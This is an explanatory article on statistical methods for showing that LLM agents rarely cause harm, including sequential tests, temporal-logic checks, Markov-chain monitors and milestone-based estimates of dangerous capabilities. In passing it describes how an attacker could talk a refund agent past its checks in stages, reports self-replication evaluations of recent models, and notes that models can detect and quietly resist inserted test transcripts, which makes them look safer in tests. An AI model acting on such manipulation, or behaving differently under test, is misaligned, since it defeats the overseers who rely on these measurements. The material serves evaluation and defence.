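If every harm rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the equivalent formula for separate runs gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) as the chance that m further runs are clean after n clean ones. After its 3,000 clean runs, the refund agent would have a 50% chance of another 3,000 clean runs and a 0.3% chance of a clean month.

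Evidence other than test runs gives only limited help. If a company's development method has produced n ultra-reliable products in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 83% after four successes. A mathematical proof of correctness covers a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence still fell short of the highest requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although its guidance accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

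People later read the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Cheaper computing has moved the limit by making very long simulated tests possible. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether the software that checks for failures works. A developer who could afford three million simulated runs of the refund agent would face that problem, because the simulated shop and automatic grader would have to be right about events that occur once in a million runs.

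One response is to require less of the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let plants assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. The shop could similarly put a payment limit between the agent and the bank. If the agent attempts an overpayment in fewer than 1% of runs and the limit misses fewer than 1% of those attempts, fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in an overpayment. Testers could support each 1% bound with 299 clean trials, and would then have at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

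The second half needs attempts like those the agent actually makes. If a safeguard blocks refunds over $100, testing it with $300 refunds, however many, won't reveal that it lets every $90 refund through. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in systems that run several independently written programs side by side. Experiments found that the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them.

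### How prior evidence lowers the number of runs

An assessor deciding whether to release an agent knows more about it than how many test runs it has passed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) criticises the RAND calculation for leaving out this kind of prior knowledge. The paper instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to make only one or two statements about the harm rate before testing, such as "I am 90% confident that it is at most one in a million". Many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system's safety after the test.

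Write w for the prior confidence that the rate is at most some goal g, and p for the larger rate that the test should rule out. For a clean test, the worst distribution puts probability w exactly at g and the rest just above p. After n clean runs, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

w(1 − g)ⁿ / [w(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − w)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. With 90% prior confidence in that goal, 69 million miles without a fatality replace RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the figure is 476 million. For the refund agent, take a goal of one in a million and a limit of one in 10,000:

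| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 51,900 |
| 50% | About 29,700 |
| 90% | About 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The 95% here is the assessor's probability, given the prior, that the rate is below the limit, not a confidence level as in the earlier tables. The run counts can therefore be compared only as guides to how long to test.

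The last row illustrates the main objection, that the conclusion can depend mostly on the prior. With 90% prior confidence, the shop's 3,000 clean runs would raise its confidence only to 92.4%. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example, in which an observer wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only 1,000. The observer must already believe before the test that this chance is 46%. Testing also cannot support a limit below the goal, however many runs are made, because the prior statement gives no reason to favour any lower rate.

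The method is therefore only as good as the reasons for the prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) list as possible reasons long successful use in other settings, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can yet prove a machine-learning system correct, and suggest basing the prior on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by ordinary means. For the refund agent, the prior would be based on the payment limit, not the language model. One of the researchers behind this work defends the approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, arguing that developers always take precautions before testing and should ask how much the testing adds. Repeating the calculation with 50% prior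 confidence is a quick way to answer that question for any safety claim of this kind.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to an assessor who suspects that the runs may not be independent. In its example, the assessor is 75% confident before testing that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed confidence in the 1-in-10,000 bound first rises and then falls.

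This happens because a system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail in a long enough test, and has only about a 0.005% chance of completing a million runs without a failure. A more likely explanation for such a record is that the tests were unrepresentatively easy or the grader missed failures, and either could hide a much less reliable system. If the assessor thinks the system might have no faults at all, confidence no longer falls, but it can still level off short of certainty. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 10% probability that the runs are positively correlated, confidence can't be guaranteed to exceed about 87.5%, however many clean runs follow. The shop would then learn more from planting a few known harms to check its grader than from another 100,000 clean runs.

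## Stopping a test early and testing rules about sequences of actions

Each run costs money, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary test's error rate holds only if they fix the number of runs beforehand. Sequential tests don't have this restriction. They need only a yes/no result from each run, so testers can use them to check for harmful events or for violations of rules about the order of an agent's actions.

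### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

A test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false positive to 5% only if it is run once. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first good result raises that chance, because each check is another opportunity for a false positive. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of two groups with no real difference between them. When they checked each study up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, 37.6% of the studies produced a false finding.

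In a safety test, the same habit makes unsafe agents more likely to pass. Extending the earlier 29,956-run test after one harm raised the chance of passing an agent whose harm rate is exactly at the limit from 5% to 7.6%. If the testers also extend it to 63,000 runs after a second harm, the chance rises to 9.4%. If they could keep extending the test indefinitely, the agent would almost certainly pass.

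### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s. It compares two harm rates after every run:

1. Choose an acceptable rate p₀ and an unacceptable rate p₁. Choose α, the allowed chance of failing an agent at p₀, and β, the allowed chance of passing one at p₁.
2. Start a running total at zero. After a clean run, add ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], which is slightly negative. After a harmful run, add ln(p₁/p₀).
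3. Pass the agent if the total falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], and fail it if the total rises to ln[(1 − β)/α]. Otherwise, do another run.

With p₀ = 0.01%, p₁ = 0.1% and 5% for both errors, the limits are −2.944 and +2.944. Each clean run lowers the total by 0.0009005, so the agent passes after 3,270 clean runs. One harm raises the total by 2.303, which takes about 2,557 more clean runs to offset. Two harms within about the first 1,850 runs fail the agent.

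The table compares this with two fixed tests, which stop early only when the agent has already had too many harms to pass.

| Test | Fails an agent at 0.01% | Passes an agent at 0.1% | Average runs at 0.01% | Average runs at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 runs, no harm allowed | 26% | 5% | 2,590 | 950 |
| About 6,300 runs, two harms allowed | 2.6% | 5% | 6,250 | 2,940 |
| SPRT | 2.4% | 5.1% | 4,160 | 2,480 |

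The first test is the shortest, but it rejects a quarter of the agents at the lower rate. Among the tests that rarely make that mistake, the SPRT saves about a third of the runs on a good agent and less on a bad one. (Wald's limits are approximate, which is why one error comes out at 5.1%.)

A pass rules out only the higher rate, p₁. An agent with a harmful-run rate of 0.03%, three times the acceptable rate, would still pass 73% of the time. A pass would support the shop's claim of fewer than one harmful run in 10,000 only if p₁ were set to 0.01%. With p₀ at 0.001%, the agent would then need about 32,700 clean runs to pass.

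The SPRT also has no maximum length. Agents with rates between the two take longest, averaging about 5,300 runs at a rate near 0.04%. A single test can last far longer. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, notes that the savings from stopping early depend on how difficult the decision is. Testers can set a maximum in advance and treat an undecided agent as not having passed, which can't raise the chance of passing an unsafe one.

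Each update assumes that the run is independent of the others. Ten clean runs of the broken-lamp task would lower the total ten times, even if that task always ends the same way. The refund agent's testers should therefore draw a new task for every run, in random order. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes software for early stopping, also warns against choosing items based on earlier results and against letting the model change during the test.

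### E-values and confidence sequences

E-values let testers stop whenever they like, for instance because the budget has run out, whereas the SPRT requires them to follow its stopping rule. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Testers multiply the e-values from successive runs and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if the product reaches 20.

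This works for the same reason that a gambler can't beat a fair game. A player who starts with $1 and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20, whatever rule the player uses to stop.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the refund agent's harm rate is at least 0.1%. A suitable e-value is the probability of the observed result at a rate of 0.01%, divided by its probability at 0.1%. It is about 1.0009 for a clean run and 0.1 for a harmful one. The product of these values reaches 20 after 3,327 clean runs, and each harmful run again increases the number of clean runs needed by about 2,557. Brannath and Fischer point out that a test of this kind is the SPRT without the limit for the opposite conclusion.

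The fixed test needs 2,995 clean runs, so the freedom to stop at any time requires about 11% more runs in this case. The testers can avoid these extra runs by comparing 0.1% with a rate of zero instead. A clean run then scores 1/0.999 and a harm scores 0, so the product reaches 20 after exactly 2,995 clean runs, but a single harm makes passing impossible.

This is an example of a general result in *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025), which proves that any fixed-size test can be turned into one that is valid at every moment and gives the same answer at the planned end. Testers track the probability that the finished test will reject the hypothesis if it is true. After 2,000 clean runs out of the planned 2,995, that probability is 37% (0.999⁹⁹⁵). If the shop has to stop there, it can later start a new test with an allowed error of 37% instead of 5%, and the combined error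 of the two tests stays at 5%.

Being free to stop a test at any time makes it less likely to detect a real effect, especially when testers don't know which alternative to compare with. Koning and van Meer give an example with 100 observations in which a fixed test detects a real shift in an average 91% of the time. A standard sequential test detects it 79% of the time if the size of the shift is known, and 47% if the size has to be estimated from the data. E-value tests also tend to give fewer false positives than their limit allows. The one in Patra and Jha's simulation gave false positives in 2.2% of studies, although its limit was 5%.

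A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has this coverage only for one planned look. Testers can build the sequence by running an e-value test against every possible harm rate and keeping the rates not yet rejected. If the e-values give equal weight to every alternative from 0 to 1, the upper limit after 3,000 clean runs is 0.37%, compared with 0.10% for the fixed test. Testers can narrow this gap by putting more weight on low rates, provided they choose the weights beforehand.

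*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values to evaluate language models and stops once the interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* does something similar with Bayesian intervals, on the grounds that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior but not on the stopping rule. That is true, but it doesn't limit the share of unsafe agents that would pass the test.

### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a testing framework released in March, applies the SPRT to agents. It also adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. An agent passes if the lower end of a Wilson interval for its success rate is at or above a threshold, and fails if the upper end is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and a person reviews it. For example, if the threshold is 85% and an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

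The third verdict, "inconclusive", is useful for safety tests because a clean result often doesn't show whether an agent meets the limit. With a limit of one harm in 10,000 runs, the refund agent's 3,000 clean runs would be inconclusive. But testers who get this verdict may be tempted to add runs, and Bhardwaj's example goes from 50 to 100 to 200 runs with an ordinary interval each time. If testers stop at the first pass, an agent exactly at the threshold is about twice as likely to pass as it would be if they checked only once, at 200 runs.

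Another worked example compares a success rate of 90% with one of 80%, allowing a 5% chance of failing the better agent and a 10% chance of passing the worse one. Bhardwaj reports 109 runs for a fixed test, and averages for the SPRT of 52 runs if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. After correcting a sign error in one of the paper's formulas, they give 190 runs for the fixed test and about 54 for the SPRT in both cases. The 190 is too high a baseline because that formula suits a comparison of two agents. Testing one agent against a threshold takes roughly 100 runs, so the SPRT reduces the number of runs by a little under half.

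The measured saving is larger, at 78%. Across four models and three kinds of task, the SPRT stopped after 22 runs, while the fixed test always used 100. However, every run succeeded, so the SPRT always reached a pass in the fewest runs possible, and the saving didn't vary. Testing an agent with a few failures would take more runs. No agent got worse at its task, so the experiment also couldn't show whether the shorter test catches one that does. Bhardwaj leaves experiments with deliberately damaged agents to a later version.

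Bhardwaj also reports a saving of 100% for the complete system, which reuses stored trajectories and makes no new runs. This can work for checking old behaviour against a new rule, but it can't show how a new version of the agent behaves. Bhardwaj acknowledges that comparing versions requires new runs.

### Rules about the order of actions

Some failures depend on order. A refund may be fine after the agent has verified the customer's identity and forbidden before. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule "no refund is issued before identity is verified" becomes

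¬refund W verified

where ¬ means "not" and W is the "weak until": no refund happens until verification does, and if verification never happens, no refund happens at all.

A script can check this by reading the log from the first step. It keeps a flag that starts as "unverified" and changes when the verification tool reports success. If a refund appears while the flag is still "unverified", the run has broken the rule. Both runs in the broken-lamp example break it, including the one that correctly refunds $40, because neither verifies anyone. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks the traces of tool-using agents against temporal rules like this one, and illustrates the need for such checks with two runs that reach the same final answer through different steps.

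Rules that require something to happen are harder to score. A rule such as "Every refund is eventually followed by a message to the customer" can be judged only when the run is over. A run that is cut off by its limit at step 50 breaks the rule even if the agent would have written the message at step 51.

The formula can also be wrong. The rule above would accept a run in which the agent verifies one customer and refunds another, so it needs to require the same customer in both events. Leaving the translation to a language model is risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Testers should try each formula on a few handmade logs, including some that should pass and some that should fail.

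### Statistical model checking

Model checking means determining whether a system satisfies a formal rule. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the statistical form, in which testers run the system many times, evaluate the rule on each run and attach a statistical guarantee to the result. They don't need to know how the system works inside.

Each run of the refund agent either breaks the verification rule or doesn't, so the testers can use a fixed-sample test or the SPRT to check whether the violation rate is below a limit. Both tests require independent runs that resemble real use, and a log that records the events correctly. They make no assumption about how the steps within a run depend on each other, so they remain valid when hazards depend on the run's history.

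Runs without a refund satisfy the rule automatically. If 3,000 independent runs contain no violation but only 2,000 of them include a refund, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.10% for all runs and 0.15% for runs with a refund. The second figure is more useful if refund requests are more common among real customers than in the test tasks.

Checking another rule on the same logs takes almost no extra work. But if testers invent a rule after spotting a suspicious run, that run can't count as unbiased evidence of how often agents break the rule, so they need new runs to estimate that.

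### Learning a Markov chain from trajectories

In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) compute the probability of harm from a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They aim to warn of danger while a run is still going, which a verdict on finished runs can't do.

An expert first chooses a few yes/no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. The program then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so that transition has a probability of 16.8%.

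A program called PRISM uses these transitions to calculate the probability of staying safe from each state. If x(s) is the probability of eventually reaching harm from state s, then

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) x(s′)

with x equal to 1 in the harmful state and 0 once a run has ended safely. Suppose that at each step an unverified refund run has a 10% chance of verifying the customer, a 4.9% chance of ending and a 0.1% chance of issuing a refund, and otherwise stays as it is. The chance that it ever breaks the rule is 0.1/(10 + 4.9 + 0.1), or 0.67%.

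The chain doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare harm. If all the recorded runs start in the same state and end either safely or in harm, the chain built from the plain counts gives an overall harm probability equal to the share of harmful runs, which is zero if no run was harmful.

Wang and Wei avoid such zeros by adding one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. Suppose 3,000 refund runs each pass once through a state with four possible next states, and none moves to the harmful one. The added count alone makes the adjusted probability of harm 1/3,004, or 0.033%, which is more than three times the shop's limit.

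### Where abstract states go wrong

If a state merges safe and dangerous situations, the chain assigns both the same risk. Suppose 1% of the refund runs in the state "identity verified, order open" have the wrong customer's order open, and half of those end in a wrong refund. The chain assigns a risk of 0.5% to every run in that state. The true risk is 50% for the runs with the wrong order open and zero for the others, but a monitor that raises an alarm at 10% would flag none of them. Adding the fact "the order belongs to the verified customer" would separate the two groups, but someone has to think of including it. Adding facts also creates more states, with fewer observations of each.

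Wang and Wei acknowledge that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover errors from a bad choice of states. The guarantee is also loose for rare harms, because it only puts the computed probability within ten percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. Achieving that guarantee for the household tasks would take between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs per task, and the experiments used 30.

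The monitor was still useful in those experiments. Without it, a GPT-4o mini agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of household tasks and completed 59.4%. When the monitor stopped every run with less than a 90% predicted chance of staying safe, the unsafe share fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. When the monitor warned the agent instead of stopping it, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.1% of tasks and completed 47.7%.

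A second experiment used a driving system with no language model. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms, but at 50% it flagged three-quarters of the safe drives, and at 70% it flagged all of them. The monitor's probabilities can therefore rank situations by danger, but they are a poor basis for claims about how often harm occurs.

### How far these methods have reached language-model agents

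Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Thirteen use temporal logic, and only one, ProbGuard, relies on probabilistic methods. The counts are rough, because a repeat of the search found ten eligible papers the review had missed.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also applies Markov chains to the reliability of agents, and *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to the programs that verify agents' work. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) computes probabilities for a model's text output. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) gives exact answers without sampling, but only for a model that chooses each action from the current state alone. This method doesn't apply to the refund agent, whose choices depend on everything in its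 context.

Statistical model checking has barely been tried on AI agents. Blando and colleagues applied it to a simulation of neighbourhood segregation in which one simulated resident used a language model to classify its neighbours. The language model made no detectable difference to the outcome but made the simulation much slower.

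## Testing a long task one stage at a time

Some harms take several steps, and an agent that rarely gets past the first gives testers almost no evidence about the rest. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a thief could talk the refund agent into sending money to the thief's bank account. The agent would have to accept the thief as a real customer, change the email address on the account, change the bank details and then issue a refund. If it refuses at the identity check in 99 of 100 runs, only one run tests whether it would change the email address. In tests like this, "success" means that the agent completes the harmful task.

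### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already done everything before, and multiply the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_k | M_{k−1})

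Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of passing milestone 2 after passing milestone 1.

If an agent passes each of two stages 5% of the time, it completes the task once in 400 runs on average. A test of 100 complete runs has a 78% chance of producing no successes, and the standard error of the estimated success rate is 0.50 percentage points. Running each stage 100 times reduces the standard error to 0.16 points at a similar cost, because each stage is only part of a run. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that splitting a task into milestones never increases the variance of the estimate when each stage gets as many runs as the complete task would. The proof omits some small terms, but the result still holds when they are included.

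The estimate can still be biased. Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each stage 100 times, starting each stage after the first from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one. The success rate of the complete runs fell inside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks when success required getting every milestone right in order. When only the final answer counted, the success rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low on all seven.

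| Task | Milestone estimate | Complete runs, all milestones in order | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse a table of food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Write three linked scripts | 67% | 72% | 76% |

The last row is one of two tasks where the rate was less than two points above the interval, a gap that noise in 100 runs could explain. The other three gaps are far too large for noise to explain. The agent often reached the right answer without passing every milestone, and the milestone method doesn't count those runs as successes. In a test for a dangerous ability, an estimate that is too low is more harmful than one that is too high.

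Phuong and colleagues used a fallback method for stages that the agent never passes. At each step, the model writes several possible actions, ordered from most to least probable, and a human expert picks the first one that makes progress. If the expert picks number i, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Each step therefore at least halves the estimate, even if every option was good. On one trivial task that the agent completed in 96% of runs, the method estimated a success rate of 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues found that its estimates correlated little with the true rates.

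### What a failed attempt erases

A thief whose first message fails will probably send another. The product of the stage rates is the chance of completing the task in one pass, but the shop also needs to know the chance of completing it over a whole campaign of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance over a campaign depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

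They model the task as a chain of k milestones. The state is the number of milestones passed so far. Each attempt is one try at the next milestone and uses up one unit of a budget of B attempts. A success moves the state forward by one. After a failure, there are three possibilities:

- Under full reset, the agent goes back to the beginning.
- Under full retention, it keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt.
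- With checkpoints, it goes back to the last point at which it saved its progress.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. Under full reset, the agent must succeed k times in a row to complete the task. Such a streak can start at any of the first B − k + 1 attempts and has probability pᵏ at each, so the risk is at most (B − k + 1)pᵏ, or roughly Bpᵏ when the risk is small.

Under full retention, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are C(B, k) ways to place them, which is close to Bᵏ/k! when B is much larger than k. The risk is therefore roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!, as long as Bp is small. With four milestones, doubling the budget doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

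The general bound covers checkpoints too. If they divide the task into a segments, the risk is at most

C(B − k + a, a) × p₁p₂…p_k

The first factor is the number of combinations of times at which the agent could finish the segments. It equals B − k + 1 with one segment and C(B, k) with k segments.

For four milestones with a 1% success rate each, the chance of completing the task is approximately:

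| Budget | Full reset | One checkpoint, halfway | Full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 attempts | 0.001% | 0.5% | 99% |

The shop partly controls which column applies. If one refused request ends the conversation and undoes any recent account changes, the thief has to start again. But if a new email address stays in place after the agent refuses to change the bank details, the thief keeps that progress.

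Developers also deliberately build agents that keep their progress. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that collects training examples for computer-use agents. Whenever an attempt passes a milestone check, the system saves the workspace and the agent's context, and the next attempt starts from there. Anyone who claims that failures send an agent back to the beginning should therefore explain why it can't save its progress.

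### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the model to a published result from Phuong and colleagues, who tested the abilities an agent would need to spread on its own (self-proliferation), such as setting up infrastructure or acquiring resources. In a task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each made ten unaided runs at each of four milestones and failed every time. Phuong and colleagues reported a Bayesian upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of success in one complete trial, but gave no limit for a campaign.

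The reanalysis asks how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. It begins with all the combinations of stage success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time:

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰ ≥ 0.025

If the four rates are equal, each can be as high as 8.81%. Equal rates also give the largest possible product, 0.0881⁴, or about one in 16,600. Under full reset, the risk within B attempts is then at most (B − 3) × 0.0881⁴, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts.

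This bound is slightly pessimistic because it lets a streak begin at any attempt, including one in the middle of a pass that is about to fail. A computer-assisted proof avoids this by dividing the combinations of rates into about 1.3 million small regions and bounding the exact risk in each. This raises the limit to 185 attempts. At 186, four equal rates give a risk just above 1%.

Under full retention, the same forty failures support only ten attempts. With every stage at 8.81%, the risk is 0.8% after ten attempts, 1.2% after eleven and above 99.9% after 169. The record therefore supports almost no safety claim under full retention, though it supports a strong one under the other reset rule.

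These limits apply to attempts at single milestones, so a complete trial that fails at the third milestone uses three attempts. Under full reset, the limit is 166 complete trials.

More testing helps much more under full reset:

| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Attempts supported, full reset | Attempts supported, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
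| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

The full-reset column uses the simpler bound. Its last row warrants caution because testers can turn four milestones into six just by dividing the same task more finely. That takes 20 more test runs, but most of the gain comes from including two more small numbers in the product.

The reanalysis provides little evidence about current models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and found two on autonomous replication, with conflicting results. Newer models do much better. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that success in its replication tests rose within a year from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6.

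### Do prepared states resemble reached ones?

All these limits assume that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the agent's rates in real use. The stage tests can't verify this.

The choice of starting state can greatly change the result. On the hardest of the ten tasks that Højmark and colleagues used, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. The estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second stage started from those runs and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. One of the 100 complete runs succeeded, which is too little evidence to say which start was more realistic.

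A prepared state also contains messages that the agent never wrote, and some models can detect them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took models' earlier output and inserted text that contradicted the models' usual preferences on harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. When asked whether anyone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never flagged its own output. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, models that were only told to continue almost never mentioned a replaced message.

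Testers can't rely on that silence, because a model can resist inserted text without commenting on it. When the inserted text was a piece of reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. It may have been reacting to the opinion in the text rather than to signs of tampering, but either reaction could spoil a stage test. Suppose the shop writes a transcript in which the refund agent has already accepted a thief as a customer. The agent might back out of that conversation but carry on if it had made the mistake itself. Ten failed attempts at theft that start from the transcript would then make the agent look safer than it is.

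Clean prepared states can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is, which is safer than underestimating the danger. This would happen if a harmful task behaved like Zhao's arithmetic chains, where a model made fewer errors on the second half when it started there afresh.

Testers can reduce the problem by starting from states that the agent reached itself, as multilevel splitting does (the next section explains how). If the agent never reaches the states they need, testers can prepare states for a similar but easier task and check whether the stage results predict how often complete runs of that task succeed.

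### Other routes and hidden causes

The model also holds only if the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal another way. If the refund agent can send money to a gift card, the thief doesn't need to change any bank details, so even many failures at that stage don't show that the risk is low. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that such routes are common even in tasks designed to be strictly sequential. Testers should also do some complete runs that they score only by outcome. Any success that bypasses a milestone shows that the chain is wrong.

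The remaining assumption is the strictest. The agent's chance of passing the next milestone must never exceed the rate that applies in the stage tests, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. It isn't enough for the chance to stay below that rate on average. The agent may remember earlier attempts, change its approach or get help from a user, as long as none of this raises its chance above that rate.

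Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues demonstrate this with two milestones, full retention and a budget of two attempts. A hidden cause is present in a share r of campaigns, and attempts succeed only when it is present. Tests that start afresh at either milestone measure a success rate of r. Multiplying the two rates gives r², but the agent completes the task with probability r, because passing the first milestone means that the cause is present and the agent will also pass the second. If r is 1%, the true risk is one in 100, while the milestone method gives one in 10,000.

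For the refund agent, the hidden cause could be a phrase that makes the model treat the thief as a supervisor. If the phrase works at the identity check, it will probably work for the email address and bank details too. A thief who learns from each refusal also breaks the assumption, because the thief remembers those lessons after the conversation ends.

The same problem would remove most of the benefit of testing in stages. If a hidden cause could make all four stages of "Implement paper" succeed together, and each test run had an independent chance of containing it, the forty failures would show only that the cause is present less than 8.8% of the time, the same bound that forty failed complete runs would give. The much lower figure of one in 16,600 depends on the cap. Earlier work on software reliability, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite, also concluded that testing parts separately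 gains nothing over testing the whole system if failures can depend on each other in any way.

The shop can't tell from a record with no successes whether successes at different stages tend to occur together. It could check this in a copy of the agent with weaker safeguards, where successes are common. If the copy passes the bank-details stage more often after passing the earlier stages itself than when it starts from a prepared state, multiplying the stage rates will underestimate the risk.

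### Dividing the runs among the stages

If the assumptions hold, testers can calculate how many failures they need before they start. They choose the confidence level 1 − α, the acceptable risk ε and the budget B, and decide which segments to test. If those a segments contain K milestones, each milestone needs

n = ln(1/α) / (K × τ), where τ = −ln[1 − (ε / C(B − k + a, a))^(1/K)]

failed runs, rounded up, and no successes. The formula gives these numbers for four milestones, a budget of 1,000 attempts, a 1% risk and 97.5% confidence:

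| Where the agent keeps its progress | Failed runs needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16 at each milestone | 64 |
| After milestone 2 | 77 at each milestone | 308 |
| After milestone 3 | 57 at each of the first three, none at the fourth | 171 |
| After every milestone | 1,316 at each milestone | 5,264 |

Without stages, supporting the claim in the first row would take roughly 370,000 complete runs with no successes. Staging reduces the number of runs so much that its assumptions are worth checking first.

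In the third row, testing all four milestones would take 308 runs, so leaving out the last one and assuming that the agent always passes it takes fewer runs. An agent with a 1% chance of passing the fourth milestone needs about 100 attempts to pass it, but one with a 1% chance at each of the first three needs about a million to pass them in a row. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, only the first three milestones together offer much protection.

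Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the acceptable risk is very small, the test that needs the fewest runs divides them equally among the milestones in segments that the agent would rarely complete within the budget, and gives almost none to segments that it would almost certainly complete. A segment between these extremes gets a reduced share. Under full retention, equal division is the best plan for any budget, apart from rounding. The theory counts only runs, not the work of preparing states, which could make some stages much more laborious to test than others.

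As with any fixed-size test, testers have to settle the plan, including which stages count, before they see any results.

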